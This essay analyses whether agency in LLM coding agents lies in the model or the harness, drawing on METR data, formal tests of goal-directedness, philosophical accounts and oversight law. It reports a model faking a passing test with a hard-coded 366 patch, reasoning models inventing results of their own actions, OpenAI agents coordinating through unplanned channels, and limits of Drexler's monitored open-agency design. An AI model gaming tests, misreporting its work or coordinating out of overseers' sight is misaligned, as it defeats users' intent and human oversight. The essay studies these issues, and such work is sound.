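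The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 proved to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. On small budgets, the agents were sometimes better value than people. METR calls the point at which people become cheaper the expenditure horizon, and it lay between $0 and $3,300 for the six models. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. If people needed twice as long, the agents would compare much more favorably.

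### From more code to more output

A person who delegates a task has to explain it, wait, and check the result. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. Delegating then saves time on average only if explaining and checking take less than 3*p* hours. With OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks, this limit was about 41 minutes in March and 83 minutes in October.

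This calculation leaves out two things that matter in practice. A failed attempt may still contain something useful, which raises the limit. A reviewer may also miss a fault, and finding it later can take more than the three hours. Checking can be quick when a good test exists, as with the repair of `dates.py`, but for a change to a program's design it may take nearly as long as doing the work.

Review also limits the total speed-up. METR points out that if reading, correcting and understanding an agent's code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, the work can't go ten times faster, however quickly the agent writes. In an earlier METR study, experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from the AI tools of early 2025, when the best models had 50% horizons of about an hour.

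Demirer, Musolff and Yang find a similar pattern in newer data. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. For each release, people have to decide what to build, review the code and deal with whatever breaks, so faster coding may only leave more work waiting for them. The download figures suggest a further limit, since more software doesn't by itself bring more users.

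People's estimates of the benefit can be much higher than any measured effect. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses its models internally. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

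The two numbers are compatible because research also needs computing time and good ideas, so a twelvefold increase in one person's output may speed up the whole company far less. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Even if AI caused only half of the acceleration, that would be a large effect for tools that fail at so many open-ended tasks.

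OpenAI's researchers behave as if the agents were useful. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of model calls a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. They don't pay for the calls, and their employer sells the product, so the usage figures are weaker evidence than the same spending by an ordinary customer would be.

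Ordinary customers report slower gains. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share that reported any effect of AI on earnings was still 37%. The survey doesn't show how large those effects were or whether the newer projects have had time to pay off.

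## Tests for which part of the system is the agent

A system's success rate can't show which part selects actions towards the goal, because a repaired `dates.py` looks the same whether a programmer's script or a model chose the steps. Researchers have proposed several tests for agency, some of which require only observation, while others require changing something and observing the effect. These tests were not designed to separate a model from its harness, but they can be tried on the three versions of the failing-test task: the fixed chain, the loop and the program that the model writes itself.

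### Who makes which choice

A list of the choices in each version, and of who makes them, is a useful start:

| | Fixed chain | Loop | Model-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | User | User | User |
| Available actions | Programmer | Programmer | User, who grants the functions |
| Order of steps | Programmer | Model | Model |
| What the next context contains | Programmer | Programmer's rule, applied to what the model requested | Model |
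| What counts as success | Programmer | Model | Model |
| Stopping point | Programmer | Model, within a turn limit | Model |

The model never sets the overall goal. In the loop, it takes over deciding the order of steps, whether the work has succeeded and when to stop. In the third version, it also controls what goes into the next context, so it can leave out a test result that the loop would have appended.

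The table isn't enough to show where the agency lies, because a part of the system can make choices that serve no goal. If a programmer replaced the model in the loop with a random number generator that picked tools, file names and edits, the generator would determine the order of steps and the stopping point, as the model does now. But the repair would almost never succeed, and few people would call the generator an agent.

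### Exchanging the model or the code

The grids of models and harnesses recorded scores, but a score can rise while the plan stays the same. In a substitution test, the tester replaces the model and the code in turn, keeping the other fixed, and records whether each replacement changes the sequence of actions or only how often the system succeeds.

In the fixed chain, the code determines the plan. A weaker model might name the wrong file or write worse patches, but the script would still make six calls in the same order. If the programmer switched to a script that uses a second call to criticise each draft, the plan would change even though the model stayed the same.

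In the loop, the plan depends mostly on the model. One model may try a small edit and correct it after the next test failure, another may write the full leap-year rule straight away, and a third may read every file first. Renaming the tools or changing the request format would probably change each model's approach very little. In the model-written program, the plan is the program itself, so another model might write one that requests one draft instead of three, or leaves out the tests.

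O'Connor's experiments provide some evidence. GPT-5.4 mostly rebuilt the familiar loop in SPELL, so its habits persisted despite a radical change of code. But the harness also influenced the plan. SPELL's instructions covered when to discard old tool results, and the model often discarded them. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high cut its total token use in SPELL by about a third, because it kept less in its context, but had no such effect in Codex CLI. How the model managed its context therefore depended on both the model and the harness.

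Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, draws a different conclusion from the fact that models are interchangeable. She defines the agent as the external software (an orchestrator, tools, memory and policies) and treats the model as only a component, because a company can swap the model and "the agent persists". She also says that this software determines the next step.

That is right about a chain but wrong about a loop, where the code only carries out the next step the model requests. Persistence is also weak evidence about which part makes the decisions. A shop can replace its manager and still persist, even if the manager made all the decisions. Vishnyakova's definition works better for accountability, since the company that owns an agent sets its permissions and answers for its actions, whichever model it uses.

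### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

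An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, so a mouse that pursues cheese will switch to left. To identify the goal, the experimenter then makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese would stop adapting to the ice, while one that wants to be in the right-hand square would continue.

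For the failing test, a comparable intervention is to have the library generate `calendar_rules.py` from a template before every test run. This overwrites any edits to the file, so only changes to the template last.

The fixed chain reads the files that its first call named, requests five patches for `calendar_rules.py`, finds that all of them fail and returns nothing. It will repeat this failure until the programmer reads the log and adds a step that looks for templates. The programmer and the script therefore adapt together, while the script alone does not. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about thermostats. If somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

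The chain can adapt somewhat, because it keeps only patches that pass the tests. If a new version of Python broke two of the five patches, the script would select from the other three without the programmer's help. It can handle a change only if at least one of its patches happens to work with that change already, and the programmer has to handle any others.

In the loop, the model edits `calendar_rules.py`, and the harness returns the same test failure as before. The model rereads the file and finds the old rule restored, under a comment that names the template. It edits the template and the tests pass. Nobody has changed the loop's code, so the adapting system includes the model. It also includes the part of the harness that returns the results, because without the second failure the model would have had no reason to look further.

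When the model writes the programs, the system adapts between one program and the next. The model writes the first program before it has any results. If all three drafts fail, `next_call` sends them back to the model, and the next program can look for the template. The call doesn't include the test output, so the model has less information than in the loop. If the model had left out `next_call`, the system wouldn't have adapted at all.

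These conclusions are less certain under a strict reading of the definition. Kenton and colleagues write that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent by itself, because it is frozen after training, but that the training process is an agent. A model's weights are also frozen during a run. On this reading, the loop doesn't adapt its policy when it finds the template, because it follows a fixed rule that already covered such cases.

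Whether that reading is right depends on what counts as a trial, since the mouse adapts from one trial to the next. If each repair job is a trial and starts with an empty context, the loop will edit the wrong file first on every job, even if it has found the template many times before. If the harness saves the note "edit the template", the loop's first move changes on the next job, so a few lines of memory code are enough to make the system adapt from job to job. If each turn is a trial, the loop adapts without any notes.

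The procedure can also fail to separate two agents. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a game in which a person and a robot have the same objective, and it wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The situation is similar when a programmer and a model are both working to make the tests pass. The procedure could therefore show that the programmer and the loop adapt together without showing how to divide the agency between them.

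### Explaining behaviour by goals or by mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, need no interventions. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less competently. If each kind starts with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

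P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent explanations, and *D* is the average under the device explanations. Both averages can weight some explanations more than others.

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, since "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of weights needed to describe its mechanism.

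The researchers tested the method on an object moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The agent explanation was still more likely when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device was unlikely to get there by accident. In another run, the object changed its target halfway, and the odds favoured the agent explanation only if it allowed for changes of goal. The result therefore depends on which explanations the observer considers.

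In the fixed chain, assuming a goal helps to predict the patches but not the order of steps. Five lines of Python are enough to predict that order perfectly. But a mechanical explanation of the patches would need the model's billions of weights, while "it is trying to make the test pass" is short and rules out nearly all other text. In the loop, a goal also helps to predict the order of steps, for example that the model will open the file from which `dates.py` imports its rule. With the model-written program, the best explanation can change during a run. A goal best explains why the model wrote those eight lines, but once they exist, they predict what happens next better than the goal does.

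This method and the causal definition give different answers for AlphaGo's network. Orseau and colleagues consider it a clear case for an agent explanation. Kenton and colleagues don't count the network as an agent without its training, because a frozen network wouldn't adapt if someone changed the rules of Go. They also object that a comparison based only on observed behaviour can mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent, because the rock happens to be ideal for stopping water. The objection also applies to chains, since a script that always edits the right file may do so only because all the faults so far have been in that file.

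*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defends treating simple systems as if they were agents, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack some important property. This is a reasonable way to study them but doesn't help much in locating the agency. Orseau and colleagues assume that somebody has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs, and they tested only small grids, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out.

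### How well a goal predicts the choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single choice between *n* options, it is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(choice) − ln(1/*n*)]

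Here π_β gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). A β of zero means random choice, and a large β means nearly perfect pursuit of the goal. Taking the maximum over β finds the degree of competence that best fits the system, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

Suppose the fault is equally likely to be in either of two files, and a model edits the right one 80% of the time. The best prediction is also 80%, so the score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19. A model that always edits the right file scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that picks at random scores zero. A model that always edits the wrong file also scores 0.69, because always being wrong is as unlikely by chance as always being right.

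The order of steps in the fixed chain scores zero, since the script has only one possible next step and ln 1 = 0. But if an analyst also counts three steps that the script could never take, and the step it does take is the best of the four, the score rises to ln 4, or 1.39, the maximum for four options, although the script is the same.

A system scores zero towards anything it can't affect. In the three-line script from the first version of the task, even the best model scores zero towards repairing the file, because its output only reaches the screen. If we add a line that saves the file, the same model can score well. This doesn't mean the new line supplies the goal, since a script that saved random text would also affect the file but still score zero.

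The result also depends on which effects are measured. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs reveals little, because any deterministic system looks maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. For a coding agent, files and test results are more informative. But a patch that returns a hard-coded 366 and one that corrects the leap-year rule look equally directed towards passing the test unless somebody also checks other dates. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about more capable systems, which may succeed while pursuing a different objective that good behaviour happens to serve. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internals could eventually help, but consider behavioural measures more practical for now.

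### Do models use the abilities they have?

A weak model can try hard and fail, and a strong one can be careless and succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

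In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements have a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of a block, which shows how well it can measure when it has nothing else to do. The researchers then simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16.5 cm, the model achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

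Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and continued without taking them.

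The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. All the models ran in simple loops built with LangChain, so the differences probably came from the models. This is evidence against the idea that a model contributes only ability and the code contributes all the pursuit of the goal. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on one task, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

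But the experiment hardly varied the code, apart from such sentences in the prompt. A harness could measure every block ten times and give the model the average, which would reduce the typical error from 10% to about 3% and let the system build taller towers with the same model. LangChain's middleware similarly adds persistence by reminding an agent to check its work before it finishes.

The scores cover only the goal stated in the prompt. A developer may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and taking a single measurement could serve that goal well. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions, so the scores provide little evidence about current agents.

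### Where to draw the boundary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any test for agency depends on choices the tester has already made. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition can be judged only relative to such choices, which they call a reference frame. For example, a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can pass for a system whose goal is 20 degrees. Similarly, a policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

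The boundary matters most for dividing a model from its harness. These are the results for the library that regenerates `calendar_rules.py`, depending on what counts as the system:

| System | Response when edits to the file stop lasting |
|---|---|
| One model call | None, because it receives no result |
| Fixed chain | Fails on every run |
| Fixed chain and its programmer | Gains a step that looks for the template |
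| Model and loop, during one job | Finds the template after a failed edit |
| Model, loop and saved notes, over many jobs | Starts with the template on later jobs |
| Model and the company that trains it | May handle such files better after further training |

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. They show this with a common design in reinforcement learning in which one part, the critic, predicts the reward for each action and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. In a detailed model, these are two agents with different objectives. In a coarser model that includes only actions, states and rewards, they are one agent that seeks reward. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence its reward.

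Subagents raise the same issue. A search subagent can accurately be described as an agent that pursues the goal in its instructions or as just one of the main loop's tools, depending on how much detail the description includes.

For practical purposes, some frames are more useful than others, so Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame, but traffic police have a practical reason to measure it relative to the road. An engineer whose agent keeps failing wants the smallest boundary that contains the adaptation, because it shows which part to repair. In the fixed chain, this boundary has to include a person, while in the loop it contains the model and a few lines of code that return results to the model.

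### Making a difference without having a goal

Even with an agreed boundary, a part can change a system's behaviour without pursuing a goal. If a programmer lowers `MAX_TURNS` from 20 to 2, the loop will read two files and stop before it edits anything. That changes the outcome more than swapping one good model for another, but the turn limit has no goal, since it would stay at 2 even if every repair failed because of it.

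A substitution test could also lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that the model is irrelevant to the plan. Two strong models may repair the library in the same way because the task allows only one sensible approach, so exchanging them makes no difference. To check whether the model matters, someone has to change the task, for example by moving the leap-year rule to another file, and see whether the model's actions shift to that file.

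## Philosophical accounts of agency in these systems

Interventions and substitution tests can show which part of a system adapts when conditions change, but not whether that part has goals of its own or what having a goal would require. Writers on language models have defended four views of agency in these systems: that the model has no agency of its own, that the agent is a character the model portrays, that the agent is the whole system of model, memory and code, and that the only goals involved belong to the people who build and use the system.

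### A model without goals of its own

Drexler's argument starts from pretraining, where the text is fixed in advance, so the model can't avoid hard passages or steer the text towards easy ones. He concludes that a model trained only in this way has no preference between states of the world. Since such models are still very capable, he thinks they are counterexamples to the claim that intelligence entails goals. In *The Open Agency Model*, he describes them as generators of varied outputs, most of which people discard. He acknowledges one indirect influence on these outputs. People keep and copy systems whose outputs they like, which favours pleasing outputs even if no model plans to please anyone.

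The argument depends on Drexler's premise that training ignores the effects of the model's outputs. This is true of a purely pretrained model, but most models that now run coding agents have also been trained with reinforcement learning on tool use, which depends on those effects.

His conclusion could still be true. Reinforcement learning doesn't determine what inside the model produces successful behaviour. The model might pursue passing tests as a goal, follow whatever goal is in its instructions, or have a large collection of habits that work on tasks like those in training. Its behaviour on a familiar task would be the same in all three cases, but could differ on an unfamiliar one.

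The LessWrong post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* also challenges Drexler, but on different grounds. To finish a long task, a system has to keep working towards the outcome after setbacks, which is a large part of what people mean by wanting. The post grants that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or harness tries to produce them, which implies that the code contributes to the wanting. But Everitt and colleagues found that different models persisted to different degrees in similar simple loops, so some of the persistence seems to come from the model.

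Drexler kept to his position in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), after reinforcement learning on tool use had become common. He says people's intuitions about intelligence come from having known only intelligences that evolved biologically. This may explain why people expect capable systems to want things, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to expect this of a model that a company has trained to get results.

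Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also deny that models are agents, but they don't rely on next-token training. They compare ChatGPT with living things, using three conditions that a bacterium swimming towards sugar satisfies:

- Individuality: the system produces and maintains itself. A bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. ChatGPT depends on people for its existence, and its own activity leaves its weights unchanged.
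- Normativity: what is good or bad for the system follows from its own need to keep going. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it needs nutrients to survive. ChatGPT has nothing at stake, and people choose its training objective.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its environment. A hospital patient benefits from a nurse's care, but the nurse is the one acting. ChatGPT responds to prompts.

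Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a harness helps a model meet the condition of interactional asymmetry, because the model's output then shapes its later input. By this standard, the repair loop is closer to agency than a single call. But no amount of ordinary glue code satisfies the other two conditions, and neither does reinforcement learning with rewards that people set.

Part of their case is out of date. They write that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but in the repair loop the test output is enough to alert the model, with no person involved. They could answer that whoever wrote the test still set the standard of success.

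A harder question is why an agent has to keep itself in existence. Accounts that require this don't insist on metabolism. A person's habits, which get stronger when acted on, can also form an identity that maintains itself. A model's weights don't change with use, so its habits don't get stronger. A harness that saves notes on how to work and loads them for the next job comes slightly closer, although nothing would be at stake for the system if someone deleted the notes.

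### A character in the text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) agrees that the model as a whole isn't an agent but argues that it can simulate one. People with beliefs and aims wrote most of its training text, so predicting how a document continues often requires working out what its author believes and wants.

He demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Suppose A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and authors pick statements at random from what they believe. An article that opens with a statement from A is then twice as likely to come from an A-believer as from someone who believes everything. If the first *k* statements are all from A, the odds are 2^*k* to 1. After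 five they are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%, so a good predictor will continue almost as an A-believer would, without having any view of its own.

Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-believers, 89% of the articles it generated were A-type. The network had therefore learned to represent authors, and the representation affected what it wrote. But it switched among the three types from one article to the next, producing each about equally often.

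He cites a similar result with real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one unit tracked whether a review was positive, with 92% accuracy on film reviews. Holding that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

In an agent, the language model continues the instructions and the history of the run as it would continue the opening of an article. Instructions that describe a careful programmer make careful next steps more likely. A history with three requests for the same wrong file looks like the work of someone who will request it again, which may be one reason agents get stuck repeating a step.

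In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds consider a chatbot playing twenty questions as the player who has thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. The character claims to have an object in mind, but the model never selected one. A line of code could change this by saving the model's choice to a file before the first question and adding it to every later context.

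Even if the agent is only a character, its actions can do real harm, since any file it deletes is gone. Drexler himself writes that models simulate and "hence actualize" personas that act as agents. Andreas says that when a model simulates goal-directed behaviour, it has beliefs and goals in the same sense as a robot's planning software does.

Post-training also weakens the distinction between model and character. Andreas's argument relies on text by many authors who contradict each other, whereas post-training rewards similar behaviour across a huge range of prompts. GPT-5.4 kept rebuilding its familiar loop in O'Connor's SPELL, which didn't require one. If a habit appears under nearly every prompt, attributing it to a character adds little. A defender of the role-play view can reply that the same model will attack a program in one call and defend it in the next, so those goals can't belong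 to the model as a whole.

Both sides have a point, because they describe different features of an agent. The goal of attacking or defending depends on the prompt, while persistence, carelessness or a preference for short answers may stay the same when the prompt changes. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs, desires and intentions in the model itself by examining its internal representations and dispositions to act. Such an investigation would have to vary the prompt widely to avoid mistaking the goals of a prompted character for the model's own.

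### Model, memory and code together

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) treats the agent as the whole system of language model, files and code. It compares the model, which does most of the thinking, to a cerebral cortex. The files record the agent's beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. These sentences guide the agent's actions because the code determines when the model receives them and what happens to the model's replies.

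Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a program that records observations in a memory file, uses GPT-3.5 to pick out important memories, draws general conclusions from them and plans the day. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She organized it by meeting every other resident, inviting them and asking what activities they would like.

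According to a widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner fits this description, and her long list of conversations is hard to explain without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that almost all the theories of belief and desire they consider allow language agents to have both. But some theories require conscious experience, such as a disposition to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to happen.

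The same reasoning applies to the library that regenerates `calendar_rules.py` from a template. If the harness has saved the note "edit the template", the agent goes to the template first. If someone then moves the template, the agent looks in the wrong place, and an out-of-date belief is a natural explanation. This belief isn't in the model's weights, and the note has no effect until the code puts it into a context and the model acts on it.

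van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a higher threshold. They require that three factors always influence what an agent does: its accessible history, the range of things it can do, and its environment. The agent's actions have to change these factors in turn. It must also be able to form new goals while pursuing those it started with, as a capuchin monkey that learns to open food with a stone may start trying to crack other objects.

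They conclude that the agents of the time fell short because people still prescribed what the agents should learn and how. They accept that Smallville's residents qualify inside the simulation, but note that the residents sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented events. Park and colleagues, who created the residents, compared them to animated Disney characters and denied that they had genuine agency. BabyAGI is also hard to judge by this threshold, because it wrote its own tasks, including safety protocols that nobody had asked for, but had hardly any environment to act on.

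In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that adding memory and tools to a language model doesn't make it a normal agent. Like the underlying model, the system still invents facts, behaves unpredictably and is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's training. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the system will keep to a coherent goal. But people also forget things and change their minds, so these faults are a stronger reason not to rely on such systems than to deny that they are agents.

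The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a useful comparison in *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that organisations can be agents in their own right. Part of their case is that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. They discuss a panel of judges, but the problem also arises when three model calls review a patch and the code accepts it only if it fixes the bug and breaks nothing else:

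| | Fixes the bug? | Breaks nothing else? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three reviewers each answer two questions about a patch and accept it only if both answers are yes. A majority can answer yes to each question even though two of the three reviewers would reject the patch, so the programmer has to choose a rule for combining their judgments. If the code takes a majority vote on each question and combines the results, the system accepts the patch. The decision then depends on the rule as well as the reviewers, so a few lines of code contribute to the system's agency, though this contribution depends on having competent reviewers.

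The comparison is imperfect because the members of an organisation have their own goals before they join, whereas three calls to a model may not. List extended the comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which treats organisations as a precedent for thinking about the responsibility and rights of AI systems.

### Whose goals are they?

One could also accept everything about the party planner's behaviour but deny that the party was her goal, since a person typed it into her description. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that language agents store goals and break them into smaller ones, but consider them short of pure autonomy because their behaviour ultimately rests on a human-written prompt. The repair loop likewise starts only when somebody asks for a repair.

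Voyager, an agent that Millière and Buckner also describe, generated its own tasks, but its general aim came from people. It used GPT-4 to explore the video game Minecraft without human intervention. One of its modules kept proposing new tasks of increasing difficulty, and people had built that module to encourage exploration.

This line of argument would also imply that many of people's goals are not their own. Hunger comes from evolution, and many of an employee's aims come from an employer, but both count as the person's own, so where a goal came from doesn't settle whose it is now.

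Agents also do things that nobody asked for. A user who wants `dates.py` repaired doesn't want a patch that returns a hard-coded 366. That patch can be traced to a trainer whose tests failed to penalise such tricks, but the trainer didn't want it either. People's choices can therefore explain a system's behaviour even when the behaviour serves nobody's goals. The view that the goals belong to people is more convincing as a claim about who should be held responsible for the results.

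### Thin and thick agency

Millière and Buckner observe that whether "agent" is the wrong word for these systems largely depends on how thick one's notion of agency is. A thin notion requires little more than action that responds to circumstances. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and allow for degrees of it. Kenton and colleagues' causal definition is also fairly thin, since it requires only that a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Thicker notions add requirements, such as goals of one's own or a self to maintain.

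| Requirement | Fixed chain | Repair loop | Repair loop with saved notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions in the light of results | Only by discarding failed patches | Yes | Yes |
| Draws on its own past | No | Within one job | From job to job |
| Sets new goals | No | Only steps towards the user's goal | Only steps towards the user's goal |
| Keeps itself in existence | No | No | No |

Even if Barandiaran and Almendros agreed with Kenton and colleagues about every cell in this table, they would still disagree about whether the loop is an agent. They differ on how many requirements an agent has to meet, and no experiment on the loop can settle that.

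Other disagreements are about facts that researchers can find out, such as whether a model trained on whole runs has preferences that persist when the prompt changes, and whether training on longer tasks makes models harder to divert from a goal. Drexler's later position and the LessWrong post on wanting lead to different predictions here, though nobody has yet agreed on a test. A third kind of disagreement is over whether a sentence in a file can be a desire. People can know exactly what the file and the code do and still disagree about this because they hold different theories of desire.

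Calling a system an agent has practical effects even when it settles no facts about the system. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that people rely on machines but trust agents, and give agents responsibilities they wouldn't give a machine. A coding agent is an agent in the thin sense, but a manager who takes the word in the thick sense may stop checking its work.

### Oversight and legal responsibility

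If the script directs the work, a reviewer can read the script to see what the system does. From the five lines of the fixed chain, a reviewer can see that the system makes six model calls and never edits the original library. Drexler hopes to keep this advantage in much more capable systems through what he calls an open agency, in which people supply goals as prompts, several models propose plans, and independent critics compare the plans. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while others monitor the results. He contrasts this with a single agent that forms its plans internally and may conceal them.

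For `dates.py`, one set of calls could propose repairs and another could criticise them. A person would choose a repair, and a program that can edit only that file would apply it. Drexler stresses that he is dividing roles, not abilities, so a very capable model could fill any of these roles.

One reader of Drexler's post thought that the human decisions would make an open agency too slow to stop a hostile AI system. Another, who defended the proposal, guessed that running it would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. A comment on *The Open Agency Model* argued that systems with many parts can also defend their goals, as corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies do. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that dangerous superintelligent agents could still emerge, perhaps unavoidably.

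The design also assumes that the parts communicate only through the channels the programmer gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated in ways their setup did not provide for. If the parts can find other channels, the script does not fully describe the system. The critics may also not be independent if they all run on the same model.

If the model directs the work, reading the harness reveals less about what the agent will do. The fifteen lines of the repair loop show which tools the model can use and when the loop must stop, but not whether the model will fix the leap-year rule or fake the result. Finding that out requires testing the model, and changing its behavior may require further training. The code still matters for oversight because a permission check works regardless of how the model was trained.

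*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property of the system independent of its intelligence. A regulator could then limit how much a system does on its own without first deciding which part of it is the agent. But small changes to the code, such as adding saved notes, can alter a system's agency, so one measurement wouldn't cover every product that uses the same model.

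The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to people and companies, regardless of which part of a system counts as the agent. Under the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible once those rules take effect. Organisations that use such systems also have duties.

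This division suits a fixed chain, whose builder chose every step, better than it suits a loop. A company that builds a recruitment agent on somebody else's model has to answer for behaviour that may come largely from training it can't inspect. It can restrict the tools, check the results and switch to another model, but beyond that it depends on what the model's provider tells it.
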